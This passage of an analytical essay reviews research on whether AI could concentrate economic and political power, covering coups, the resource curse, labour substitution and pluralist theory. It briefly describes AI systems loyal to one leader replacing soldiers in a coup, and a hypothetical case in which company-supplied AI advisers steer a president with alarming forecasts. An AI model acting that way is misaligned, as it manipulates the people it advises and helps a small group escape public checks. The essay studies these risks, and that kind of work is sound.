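Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the computers that train still better ones, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening already. But investors currently fund much of the labs' spending, so a follower with a convincing plan can buy computers before it has customers.

### From a lead in AI to power over decisions

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes three dynamics that might turn a company's large lead over its rivals in AI into the power to govern. In a power grab, people use AI to seize control of an existing institution, such as a government. Economic forces could make a company or country so rich that it can steer institutions or ignore them. Epistemic interference damages most people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interest. This damage could be deliberate,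 as in a persuasion campaign, or could result from events moving too fast to follow.

Hadshar worries most about the three in combination. Wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier to prepare a power grab. Someone who controls a government can enrich allies and decide what the public hears. People who don't know what is going on can't easily stop either of these things. In 1967, for example, sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, because a small force can win if everyone else hesitates. Citizens face the same problem when they won't protest until they know that others will. AI might make that hesitation easier to produce, though Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three and allows that people's defences against manipulation may already be quite good.

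In Hadshar's version of the economic route, a country that grew faster than the rest of the world for long enough would, in principle, end up with nearly all of the world's resources. But she notes that it would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up much of its gain from trade and stop its technology from spreading to other countries. Even the United States has only about a quarter of world GDP, so AI would first have to roughly double its share. Hadshar thinks this is possible if one developer briefly had a monopoly on AI that could do most human work.

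Perhaps the most serious difficulty for the whole argument is that nearly everyone with power today would lose out if one group pulled away. Heads of government, generals, the owners of other large companies and the leader's direct competitors all have reason to prevent this, and they have far more means of doing so than ordinary voters. Hadshar sees this as a real source of hope. The American order that made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models is a small example of how abruptly a government can act against a leading AI company.

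But these people would have to notice in time and prefer restraining the leader to joining it. Hadshar describes an invented scenario in which they join it. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges the country's AI projects under a council of nine and gives the leading company three of the seats. The company also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block the company's merger with a rival, the advisers forecast economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

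## The case that owners and rulers will need other people less

Even a coup as small as the one in Dahomey in 1967 took sixty people willing to carry weapons, and a new government needs many more to collect taxes and run its ministries. A company or ruler with a large lead in AI will also depend on other people for as long as governing and production require human work, but AI could reduce that dependence by doing the work instead.

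*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats the need for other people as a separate check on power. People get some of what they want from governments and markets through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. But governments and companies also depend on people's work, so they do badly if those people are sick, untrained or furious. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. It also works without the slow process of exposing and remedying an abuse. For example, a government that needs engineers will build technical colleges even without pressure from the press.

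### What people can refuse to do

An owner who wants something done has to find people who can do it and persuade them to. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, explain why money is a poor way to do this. Rich investors often can't tell who is talented, talented people are scarce, and the best of them may care more about their subject than their pay. Silicon Valley companies therefore competed for programmers with stock options, free meals and a laundry service. If AI can do the same work equally well, an investor can run as many copies as he has computers for, and none of them can resign. Money would then become a much stronger channel of influence, because its owners would depend less on people with aims of their own.

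States also need people as taxpayers, and a state funded by income tax collects more when its people are healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to need more labour, taxes and military service from their populations. If AI companies earned most of a country's income, the state could fund itself by taxing those companies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where state revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of state revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

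Officials can delay an order, question it or tell a journalist about it. Vladimiro Montesinos fell from power in Peru after his bookkeeper took a video from his office. An AI system keeping his accounts would have released the video only if someone had designed it to report crimes.

Soldiers and police officers have the most dramatic power to refuse. A government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, and soldiers may decline to fire even when ordered to. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this refusal central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people, so a very small group might succeed where it would now fail, even in an established democracy.

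Drago and Laine are less sure which way automation would push the risk of a coup. A coup that uses an AI army needs fewer people to cooperate, but the army's designers can write limits into its code, such as a rule against obeying orders to surround parliament. Social norms among officers are vaguer than code but harder for one person to delete, so the protection from coded limits depends heavily on who can change the software.

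People could lose their leverage without anyone planning it, through a series of decisions that each looked sensible. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a company that keeps slow human oversight may lose customers to one that drops it, and a country may automate its defence because it expects a rival to do so. Governments will also like AI officials that don't take bribes, and people might even get better public services in the process.

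The argument is weaker if AI automates most work but not nearly all of it. If AI did 95% of the jobs in an economy, the people who did the rest might gain leverage, much as a few thousand air traffic controllers can ground a whole country's flights. The last people owners and rulers need might include employees of AI companies. Their leverage would still be a check on power, but only a small group of specialists would hold it, and they might not use it for anyone else's benefit.

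Drago and Laine also overstate when they say that powerful organisations care about people only because people bring in money or affect who stays in power. Rich democracies support people with severe disabilities who will never repay the cost. Elsewhere in the same series, Drago and Laine list three causes of the modern state's concern for ordinary people: liberal ideas, greater wealth and the state's own incentives. AI threatens those incentives, but it should also greatly increase wealth.

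### What oil did to democracy

Some governments have already had little need for taxpayers. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil, and writers on these states have long suspected that their rulers can ignore citizens. The political version of the "resource curse" is the claim that oil wealth works against democracy. Drago and Laine base their main analogy on rentier states.

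Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The best-known dissent came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They pointed out that countries with oil differ from others in ways researchers cannot observe, which might explain why so many oil states are autocracies. To deal with this, they followed individual countries over time, in some cases from as far back as 1800, and found no tendency for a country to become less democratic as its resource wealth grew.

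In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) split the same data by period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. When they raised the threshold for significant production from $100 of oil per person to $500, the ratio was five to one.

Their explanation is that until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and rulers began to receive the profits themselves. Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in how Haber and Menaldo read the histories of 53 resource-rich states. Haber and Menaldo counted 45 of them as helped or unharmed by resources, because most had become more democratic over time. But the fair comparison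 is with countries without oil, which had moved towards democracy faster.

Smith and Waldner, however, argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia were major oil producers under long-lived authoritarian governments, and both became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. They even find signs that oil helped some new democracies survive.

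Oil money has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but it has no uniform effect across the world. Most of this research is about why autocracies last, so it gives much weaker grounds for predicting that a new source of revenue would bring down an established democracy. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money. AI profits go first to companies, so the closest parallel to a modern oil state would be a government that owned the leading AI company or got most of its revenue from taxing it.

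Norway is the usual counterexample. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. It now has a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant, and ranks near the top of the world in human development. This outcome was less certain than it looks today. NUPI's *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources* describes research finding that Norway's early oil era seemed in some ways to be heading toward corruption, under the influence of powerful people in the security sector. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* finds that voters' frustration at seeing the fund grow without being able to spend it has probably lowered their trust in politics, though it calls this a mild form of the resource curse.

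Norway shows that good institutions can handle a great deal of money that nobody had to work for, but it is weaker evidence about a country where people no longer work. Most of the Norwegian state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, courts and army.

A more revealing comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither ruler needed his people's taxes. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states decide how much to share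 by judging what threatens their hold on power, and Oman's sultan had come to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. If that explains the difference, citizens who can't offer a ruler much money may still do well when he fears them, but AI that made rebellion hopeless would also remove that fear.

Rulers with oil wealth have still needed soldiers and workers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues but, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol observed, no alliance with any independent social class. In 1978 his oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 his army declared itself neutral. An AI system that could pump the oil and guard the palace would have protected him against both the strike and the army's neutrality.

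### When machines make workers less necessary

Machines can weaken workers' position or strengthen it. A crane, for example, makes a builder worth more to an employer. Economists distinguish the two cases by the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily producers can replace labour with capital (buildings, machines, computers and software). If σ is below 1, there are soon too few people to use the extra capital, and workers gain most from it. If σ is above 1, capital can do much of the work without them.

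A standard way to calculate the difference is the CES production function, named for its constant elasticity of substitution. It gives output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = [*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose that capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output. Then the income of capital divided by the income of labour is

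[*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*K*/*L*)^*r*

The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. In this example it starts at 0.35, with *K* and *L* both equal to 1, so capital earns 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54 times as much as labour. Capital per worker then rises to sixteen times its starting level. If σ is 2, *r* is ½, so the ratio of capital income to labour income rises by a factor of √16 = 4, to about 2.15, and the capital share becomes 0.68. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1, so the ratio falls to a sixteenth of its starting value and the capital share becomes 0.03.

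| After capital per worker rises sixteenfold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share (0.35 at the start) | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Output per worker, as a multiple of the start | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Wages, as a multiple of the start | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Total income of owners, as a multiple of the start | 0.14 | 8.2 |
| Output if nobody worked, as a share of normal output | 0% | 47% |

Wages roughly double in both columns, but owners lose most of their income in one and become eight times richer in the other. High wages are therefore weak evidence that workers have kept their influence.

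The bottom row is the most relevant to the dependence argument because it shows the effect of a total refusal to work. With σ at 0.5, production stops, however much capital there is. With σ at 2, an economy without workers would produce 12% of normal output at the start and 47% after the capital has built up. The owners would keep everything still produced, so a general strike would cost them 65% of their income at the start and 32% later. These figures are calculated from an invented case and ignore that a strike would stop some industries completely.

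Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that AI will move the economy from the first column to the second. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless war or heavy taxation intervenes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital and labour have complemented each other, so whenever the rich built up more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not substituted easily for labour, at least in the United States.

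That correction would stop working if robots and AI could do every job. Owners could then keep adding capital without running short of people to use it, and the share of income going to capital would approach 100%. People's incomes would depend mainly on how much capital they owned. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before redistribution stands at 0.42 and wealth at 0.75. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to exceed 0.75, because poorer people hold much of their wealth in houses, which don't help run an automated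 economy.

Some people object that there will always be demand for human teachers, athletes and musicians. Trammell and Patel reply that their argument holds as long as customers find a machine alternative close enough that spending doesn't move to the human version as the machine version gets cheaper. Nobody knows yet whether people's tastes will meet that condition. If people turned out to care a lot about having a human, labour would remain the scarce input and its share of income could even rise. Trammell and Patel also concluded that only redistributing capital could contain inequality. The economist Tom Holden challenged this, and they now accept that a tax on consumption could equalise what people have left after tax. They still want to spread the ownership of capital, because they think ownership carries power that a monthly payment doesn't.

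The weakest part of the essay's case is the step from evidence to forecast. The 77 studies describe economies in which σ was low, and the essay argues that a future technology will make it high. That may well be right, since a machine that can replace a worker completely is by definition a substitute. But the historical estimates can't show how close that change is.

### What has happened to workers so far

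The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has been around 60% of American GDP for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Trammell and Patel report that the capital share has recently reached as much as 44% in American businesses outside farming, which leaves about 56% for labour, though the capital share for the whole economy is lower and has risen less. The dependence argument predicts a fall in the labour share, but the share would also fall if large companies had gained more power to set prices, so the fall alone isn't enough to show that AI has started to replace people.

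Data on individual jobs offer more direct evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford first reported a relative decline in employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Their August 2026 update found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. But the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the gap concerns people at the start of their careers.

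Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of chatbot use in Denmark with official records and found no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the 11 exposed occupations studied. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (The Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found that the mix of American jobs was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of computing. Both studies are older than the Stanford update and used data from before AI agents took over much of the coding at the leading labs, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

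The studies also conflict less than they seem to. Young programmers are a small part of the workforce, so a large fall in their employment would barely show in a national total. A company that stops hiring beginners may not change anyone's current pay, which is what the Danish study measured. It is harder to say what caused the American gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before chatbots became popular, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. These factors are less likely to explain a gap that widened through 2026, but it is still unclear whether AI is the main cause.

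A shortage of entry-level jobs affects the balance of power mostly years later. Today's experienced engineers can still refuse to build something. If companies train few successors, in fifteen years there may be nobody whose refusal would hinder them much. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of this in which people and firms stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless, and that lack of investment helps make the expectation come true.

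### Surveillance and protest in China

Rulers began using AI against unrest before employers began using it to write code. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition systems for their police after protests in their area.

Places that expect trouble are likely to buy more cameras, which makes it hard to tell whether the cameras reduce unrest. To separate the effect of the cameras from the reasons for buying them, the study used the weather, which officials can't control. Protests are more common on pleasant days, but good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more AI for their police. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including products for private customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

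The study counted protests using news reports, so it may have missed some that censors kept out of the news. Surveillance in China, some of the densest in the world, also did not stop people in many cities from protesting against pandemic lockdowns in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Facial recognition has reduced the number of people a ruler needs for a given amount of control, but rulers still need officers to find the people it identifies.

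### Whether the vote is enough

The main reply to the dependence argument is that people in a democracy don't have to be useful to have a vote. A pensioner's ballot counts as much as a surgeon's, and governments in rich democracies are notoriously afraid to cut pensions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) applies this reply to an economy full of AI agents. Humans would still elect the government, which could tax the agents' earnings, pay everyone an income, keep AI out of critical industries and license the systems it allowed.

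Trammell and Patel add that voters might find redistribution easier than they do now. High taxes on earners may discourage work today, but nobody would need to encourage work in an economy that ran without it. People also tend to think an inherited fortune is less deserved than a salary.

Even if the voters agree, they may struggle to collect the money, because a factory that needs no local workers can be almost anywhere. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its taxes, so he puts all his new investment in the other. At returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At returns of 100%, which a fully automated economy might produce, this takes a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that such taxes could work only with international coordination, and they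 are not confident it will happen.

Kulveit and colleagues' deeper worry is that redistribution reverses the dependence between governments and citizens. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. If citizens depended on government payments instead, they would have to keep the government willing to pay. They might still vote, but the state would lose much less than it does now by taking away their rights, and it would have a new way to punish them. Pensioners have never been in quite this position, because they have working children who also vote and whose labour the state needs.

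This doesn't show that a government would take away the vote, because having less to lose by doing so isn't a motive. Politicians who owe their jobs to elections have reasons to protect them, and many people would defend elections on principle. This reply is weaker when a leader loses and won't go. An election removes him only if officials count the votes honestly, judges uphold the count and soldiers obey the winner. The outcome then depends heavily on the independence of these people, though it may not depend on voters' usefulness to the economy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about losing these people's power to refuse.

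The proposed remedies differ accordingly. Drago and Laine don't trust laws and institutions to hold on their own once the incentives have changed. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and to put off AI that replaces them, so that owners and rulers keep needing people for as long as possible. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to hold off replacement permanently, because building a full replacement becomes more profitable as wages rise. The disagreement is partly about timing. Drago and Laine accept that people will eventually become uncompetitive at most work, and they mainly want to give politics time to catch up and ownership of AI time to spread.

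Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They say a society might deliberately let many people keep enough of that ability to demand a say. They don't explain how to do this safely, and governments already use surveillance to prevent it.

Keeping people in the posts that enforce an election looks more practical than either idea. A country needs far fewer election officials, judges and officers than it needs jobs, and paying an election official who can refuse an order costs very little compared with holding back a whole economy. Officers are the difficult case, because a government that insists on human command of its weapons may fear a rival whose weapons can act without human approval.

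## The pluralist theory of power and its critics

A ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers might still face rivals with money, followers and weapons of their own. Pluralists expect power to stay divided largely because of such rivals. They claim that people losing a political contest usually have some resource the winners lack, and that losing gives them a reason to use it. They don't assume that powerful people restrain themselves or that everyone starts with equal resources.

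### Factions, unions and chain stores

In *Federalist 10*, a November 1787 newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison worried about factions, by which he meant groups of citizens whose shared passion or interest goes against other people's rights. He thought a large republic would be safer than a small one because it contains more distinct interests, so an oppressive majority is less likely to form. The members of any such majority would also live farther apart, making it harder for them to act together.

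Madison was thinking mostly of majorities, such as indebted farmers who might vote to print money at their creditors' expense. He thought ordinary voting was enough protection against a smaller faction. AI companies and their owners are a tiny minority, so his trust in elections is the part of his argument that matters most for them.

In 1951 the political scientist David Truman added that a group can influence officials before it forms. In Gilens and Page's summary of his argument (*Testing Theories of American Politics*, 2014), officials have to consider "potential groups", because people whose interests they trample on may organise and punish them.

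The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar argument about markets in *American Capitalism* (1952). He noticed that a large company's customers and workers often restrain it more than its competitors do, and he called this countervailing power. Steelworkers formed a union because they faced a few enormous employers, and the retailer Sears was big enough to buy tyres from Goodyear at roughly a third below the going price. Galbraith thought countervailing power failed during shortages, since a company that can sell everything it makes has little need to bargain.

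The losing side in these accounts rarely has more money than the winner, but it has votes, the ability to stop work, or shops that the winner needs. Bad treatment gives it more reason to use them, so resistance should grow as the winner's advantage grows. In Buterin's argument about scale, by contrast, an advantage mainly helps its holder gain a bigger one.

### Who got their way in New Haven

Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) tested these ideas on New Haven, Connecticut. The city was very unequal. In 1957 its fifty largest property owners, mostly companies, held nearly a third of its real estate by assessed value. Studies of other cities had concluded that rich businessmen secretly ran them, and Dahl wanted to know whether the same was true of New Haven.

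Floyd Hunter's study of Atlanta had relied heavily on asking people who the city's leaders were. Dahl instead studied decisions in three areas: party nominations for public office, urban redevelopment and public education. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, he used interviews and public records to try to identify everyone involved in these decisions from 1955 to 1959. He counted people as having direct influence if they successfully proposed a policy or vetoed somebody else's.

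Dahl found that few people had much direct influence and that no single group dominated all three areas. In the sociologist G. William Domhoff's summary of the findings, the mayor and his aides started new programmes and then persuaded businesses, Yale University and the public to support them. Downtown businesses could often block plans that hurt them but seldom proposed any. Dahl's team interviewed fifty prominent participants, and none hinted that a secret group was in charge.

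Dahl attributed this to how resources had spread. Before 1840 one small elite had the wealth, education, social standing and public offices. Industrialists later acquired much of the wealth, and politicians from immigrant families won office because voters liked them. By Dahl's criteria the city had 231 social notables and 238 economic notables, and only 24 people were both. He called this pattern "dispersed inequalities". People were still very unequal, but someone with a lot of one resource often had little of another. Most citizens had influence only indirectly, through elected leaders who kept their preferences in mind.

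Domhoff thinks Dahl's study was wrong on almost every key point. He reexamined redevelopment, the strongest case for the mayor's independence, and argued that business leaders and Yale had pressed for it before Mayor Richard Lee took office. Even if Dahl was right, a single city in the 1950s is a small sample.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Stone (2009) recounts that the danger Dahl's pluralism pointed to was paralysis rather than domination, because so many groups could block one another. But paralysis does not affect all sides equally. If a company can go ahead without anyone's permission, a government that can't decide has in effect let it do so.

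### Groups that never form

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider complained in 1960 that the pluralist choir sang with an "upper-class accent". Five years later the economist Mancur Olson explained why it might. Suppose a tariff would cost 100 million shoppers $5 each and bring five manufacturers $60 million each. The shoppers would lose $500 million in total, $200 million more than the manufacturers would gain. If a lobbying campaign for the tariff costs $10 million, any one manufacturer would profit from a successful campaign even if it paid for all of it. A shopper's share of an equally large campaign against the tariff would be only ten cents, but her ten cents won't decide the outcome, and she keeps her $5 if others pay to defeat the tariff. If most shoppers reason this way, the opposing campaign never happens.

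Large groups sometimes overcome this problem. Olson's exceptions include groups that offer benefits only to members, such as cheap insurance, and groups that make dues compulsory. Voting also takes much less effort than running a campaign. Schattschneider thought that business tends to win when a conflict is narrow and few people notice it, which gives the weaker side a reason to involve the public.

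The evidence favours Olson over Truman. Gilens and Page compared the positions of prominent interest groups with the preferences of average Americans. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.04 for all groups together, 0.12 for groups with a mass membership and −0.10 for business groups. Labour unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP tended to side with the average citizen, while gun owners' groups tended to take the opposite side. A typical business group had no more influence than a typical membership group, but business had more influence overall because about twice as many of its groups took part in each issue.

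### Issues that never come up

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl's method missed an important use of power. Someone who studies only decisions will overlook the matters that powerful people have kept from coming up.

Matthew Crenson later illustrated this argument by comparing two neighbouring cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. The company had hardly lobbied, but Crenson thought its reputation for power had been enough to discourage people from raising the issue.

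Dahl's defenders replied that researchers can't observe things that didn't happen. Citizens who say nothing about pollution may feel intimidated, or they may care more about their jobs. Comparing Gary with its neighbour helps, but two towns can differ in many ways. Gilens and Page partly avoided the problem by taking their list of issues from opinion polls rather than from Congress. If powerful people kept a popular proposal from reaching a vote, the proposal was still counted as having failed. Their list still omits anything pollsters didn't ask about, which could include a good deal of early AI policy.

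### A test on 1,779 proposals

Martin Gilens had collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. He estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, and then checked whether the change happened within four years. He also measured where interest groups stood:

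alignment = ln(*F* + ½*f* + 1) − ln(*O* + ½*o* + 1)

Here *F* and *f* are the numbers of groups strongly and somewhat in favour, and *O* and *o* are the numbers strongly and somewhat opposed. The logarithms make each additional group matter less than the one before. With five groups strongly opposed and none in favour, the index is ln 1 − ln 6, or about −1.8.

The wishes of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when taken separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. With the other two groups held neutral, a proposal's chance of adoption rose from about 18% when one in five affluent Americans favoured it to about 45% when four in five did. For average citizens,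 the chance stayed near 30% however many favoured the proposal. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get what they want, but only because the affluent want it too.

The two income groups wanted nearly the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. Their levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) generated artificial data in which average citizens had real influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4, and analysed them in much the same way. In more than a fifth of his trials, the estimate of that influence was essentially zero.

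In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the simpler method of counting who won. Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Proposals on which majorities disagreed | Adopted | Not adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 40 | 67 | 37% |
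| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 20 | 58 | 26% |

The near tie makes the middle look somewhat stronger than it was, because most proposals fail whoever supports them, and the middle more often opposed change. If proposals backed only by the middle and those backed only by the rich had both passed at the overall rate of 32%, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. So the rich had an edge but did not dominate. A near tie also doesn't prove that the middle had influence, because two groups that politicians ignored would each win about half of their disagreements too.

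Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that middle-income Americans could do about as well as the rich even if politicians listened only to the rich, since the proposals each group favours most tend to be the same. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that policy didn't match middle-income Americans' wishes often enough to leave them satisfied. Even when policy does match their wishes, people who get what they want only because someone more powerful agrees with them don't have power, since they will stop getting it when the agreement ends.

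Most recently, Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, tested a method used in some of Gilens's work, which was to analyze only proposals on which support among the rich and the poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns simulated a country where both groups had equal influence, and the method found almost no influence for the poor and three times the true amount for the rich. The cause was Simpson's paradox, in which combining two sets of data hides a pattern present in both. Greater support from the poor made a proposal more likely to pass, both among proposals the rich liked more than the poor did and among those the poor liked more. But the proposals the rich liked more passed more often and tended to have less support from the poor, so combining the two sets made the poor's support look irrelevant.

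Correcting the mistake did not show that the poor had influence, because the corrected method found influence for them even when Enns simulated a government that listened only to the rich. He concludes that these data can't show which income group policy follows. The 2014 model avoids Simpson's paradox, but he finds that its results depend heavily on how much survey error one assumes. When he treated the public as one group, public opinion and business groups both predicted policy, with no statistically significant difference between them.

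Proposals were still more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than others did. In the blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), the blogger asked Enns whether, given this, Gilens had really been so wrong. Enns replied that any such advantage would work through a completely different mechanism. For example, the affluent might happen to agree with whoever makes the decisions.

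This dispute is little help in judging how much influence the owners of AI companies have. Gilens and Page's affluent respondents had household incomes of about $146,000, roughly what two Californian schoolteachers earn together. Gilens and Page suspect that the truly wealthy have more influence, and Enns thinks it likely that the superrich have too much, but these surveys can't test either view. The two sides disagree less about organised groups. Both find that these groups influence policy, which supports a version of pluralism in which many groups compete but business has more of them.

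### The need for investment

Charles Lindblom, who had earlier written a book with Dahl, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a kind of power other interest groups lack. In a market economy, companies decide whether to invest and hire, and governments mostly can't order them to. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies will cut back, and people will lose their jobs and blame the government. Officials therefore try to keep companies willing to invest, even if nobody lobbies or threatens them.

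David Vogel replied in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that business often loses. From the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, Congress passed major laws on clean air, workplace safety and consumer protection that many companies opposed. Business regained influence in the late 1970s, when the economy was doing badly. Vogel thought politicians defer to business more when the public worries about growth.

By 2025 AI spending was large enough for Lindblom's argument to apply. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP but 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related shares had produced about 75% of the returns of the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He also attributed about 90% of the growth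 in the index companies' capital spending to AI-related companies. A fall in AI investment could therefore hurt pensions as well as economic growth.

The 92% overstates the dependence. It includes equipment and software unrelated to AI, and the United States imports much of the hardware, which reduces the effect on GDP. Furman also noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Neither estimate covers 2026, so neither measures how much of that year's growth or stock-market value depended on AI.

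Governments have behaved partly as Lindblom predicts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that such laws held back American companies. The G7 leaders' talk of partnership with AI companies also fits Lindblom's prediction. But these examples don't establish his explanation, because officials who fear China or want campaign donations might have done the same.

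Other decisions went against the companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The order that made Anthropic suspend two of its models is weaker evidence against Lindblom than it looks, because a government can hurt one company without frightening the others into investing less. A tougher test would be a rule that made AI investment less profitable across the industry while the rest of the economy was weak. Even then, governments would have some leverage, because AI companies need electricity and building permits and can't move a data centre once they have built it.

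### When power should stay divided

Pluralism predicts divided power under four conditions, and the criticisms help show how each can fail. The first is that there are several kinds of resources and money cannot easily buy the rest. In Dahl's New Haven, a rich man could not simply buy the popularity that won elections. If AI let its owners buy as much persuasion, expertise and loyal labour as they could afford, inequalities that are now dispersed could again accumulate among the same people.

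People must also be free to organise. Truman's potential groups restrain an official only if she believes they could form, so surveillance that stops people from organising would remove this restraint even if it never led to an arrest. Olson's argument means that legal freedom isn't enough for large groups, which also need benefits that only members receive, an existing organisation or an easy way to act, such as voting.

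Decisions must also be visible, because people can't resist a choice they don't know anyone has made. Passing a law leaves a public record, but an AI company can change how its assistant answers political questions without announcing it, and a regulator may quietly drop a rule because it expects the industry to object.

Finally, the losing side needs time to organise. U.S. Steel began in 1901 with about two-thirds of American steel production, but its workers did not win union recognition until 1937, two years after Congress passed a law protecting the right to organise. The countervailing power Galbraith described took 36 years to develop, and it still worked because the mills could not run without the steelworkers.

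## Why pluralists expect AI to leave power divided

People who lose out to AI may not have decades to organise, as the steelworkers did, and their employers may stop needing them. Some pluralists expect power to stay divided anyway because they think organisations will adopt AI slowly, leaving time for checks to work. Others think AI will make it much easier for ordinary people to organise. Still others doubt that power will stay divided by itself and want laws and technology designed to divide it.

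### The pace of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will be adopted slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Even after a sudden breakthrough, a hospital or bank still has to retrain its staff, satisfy its regulators and change how it works.

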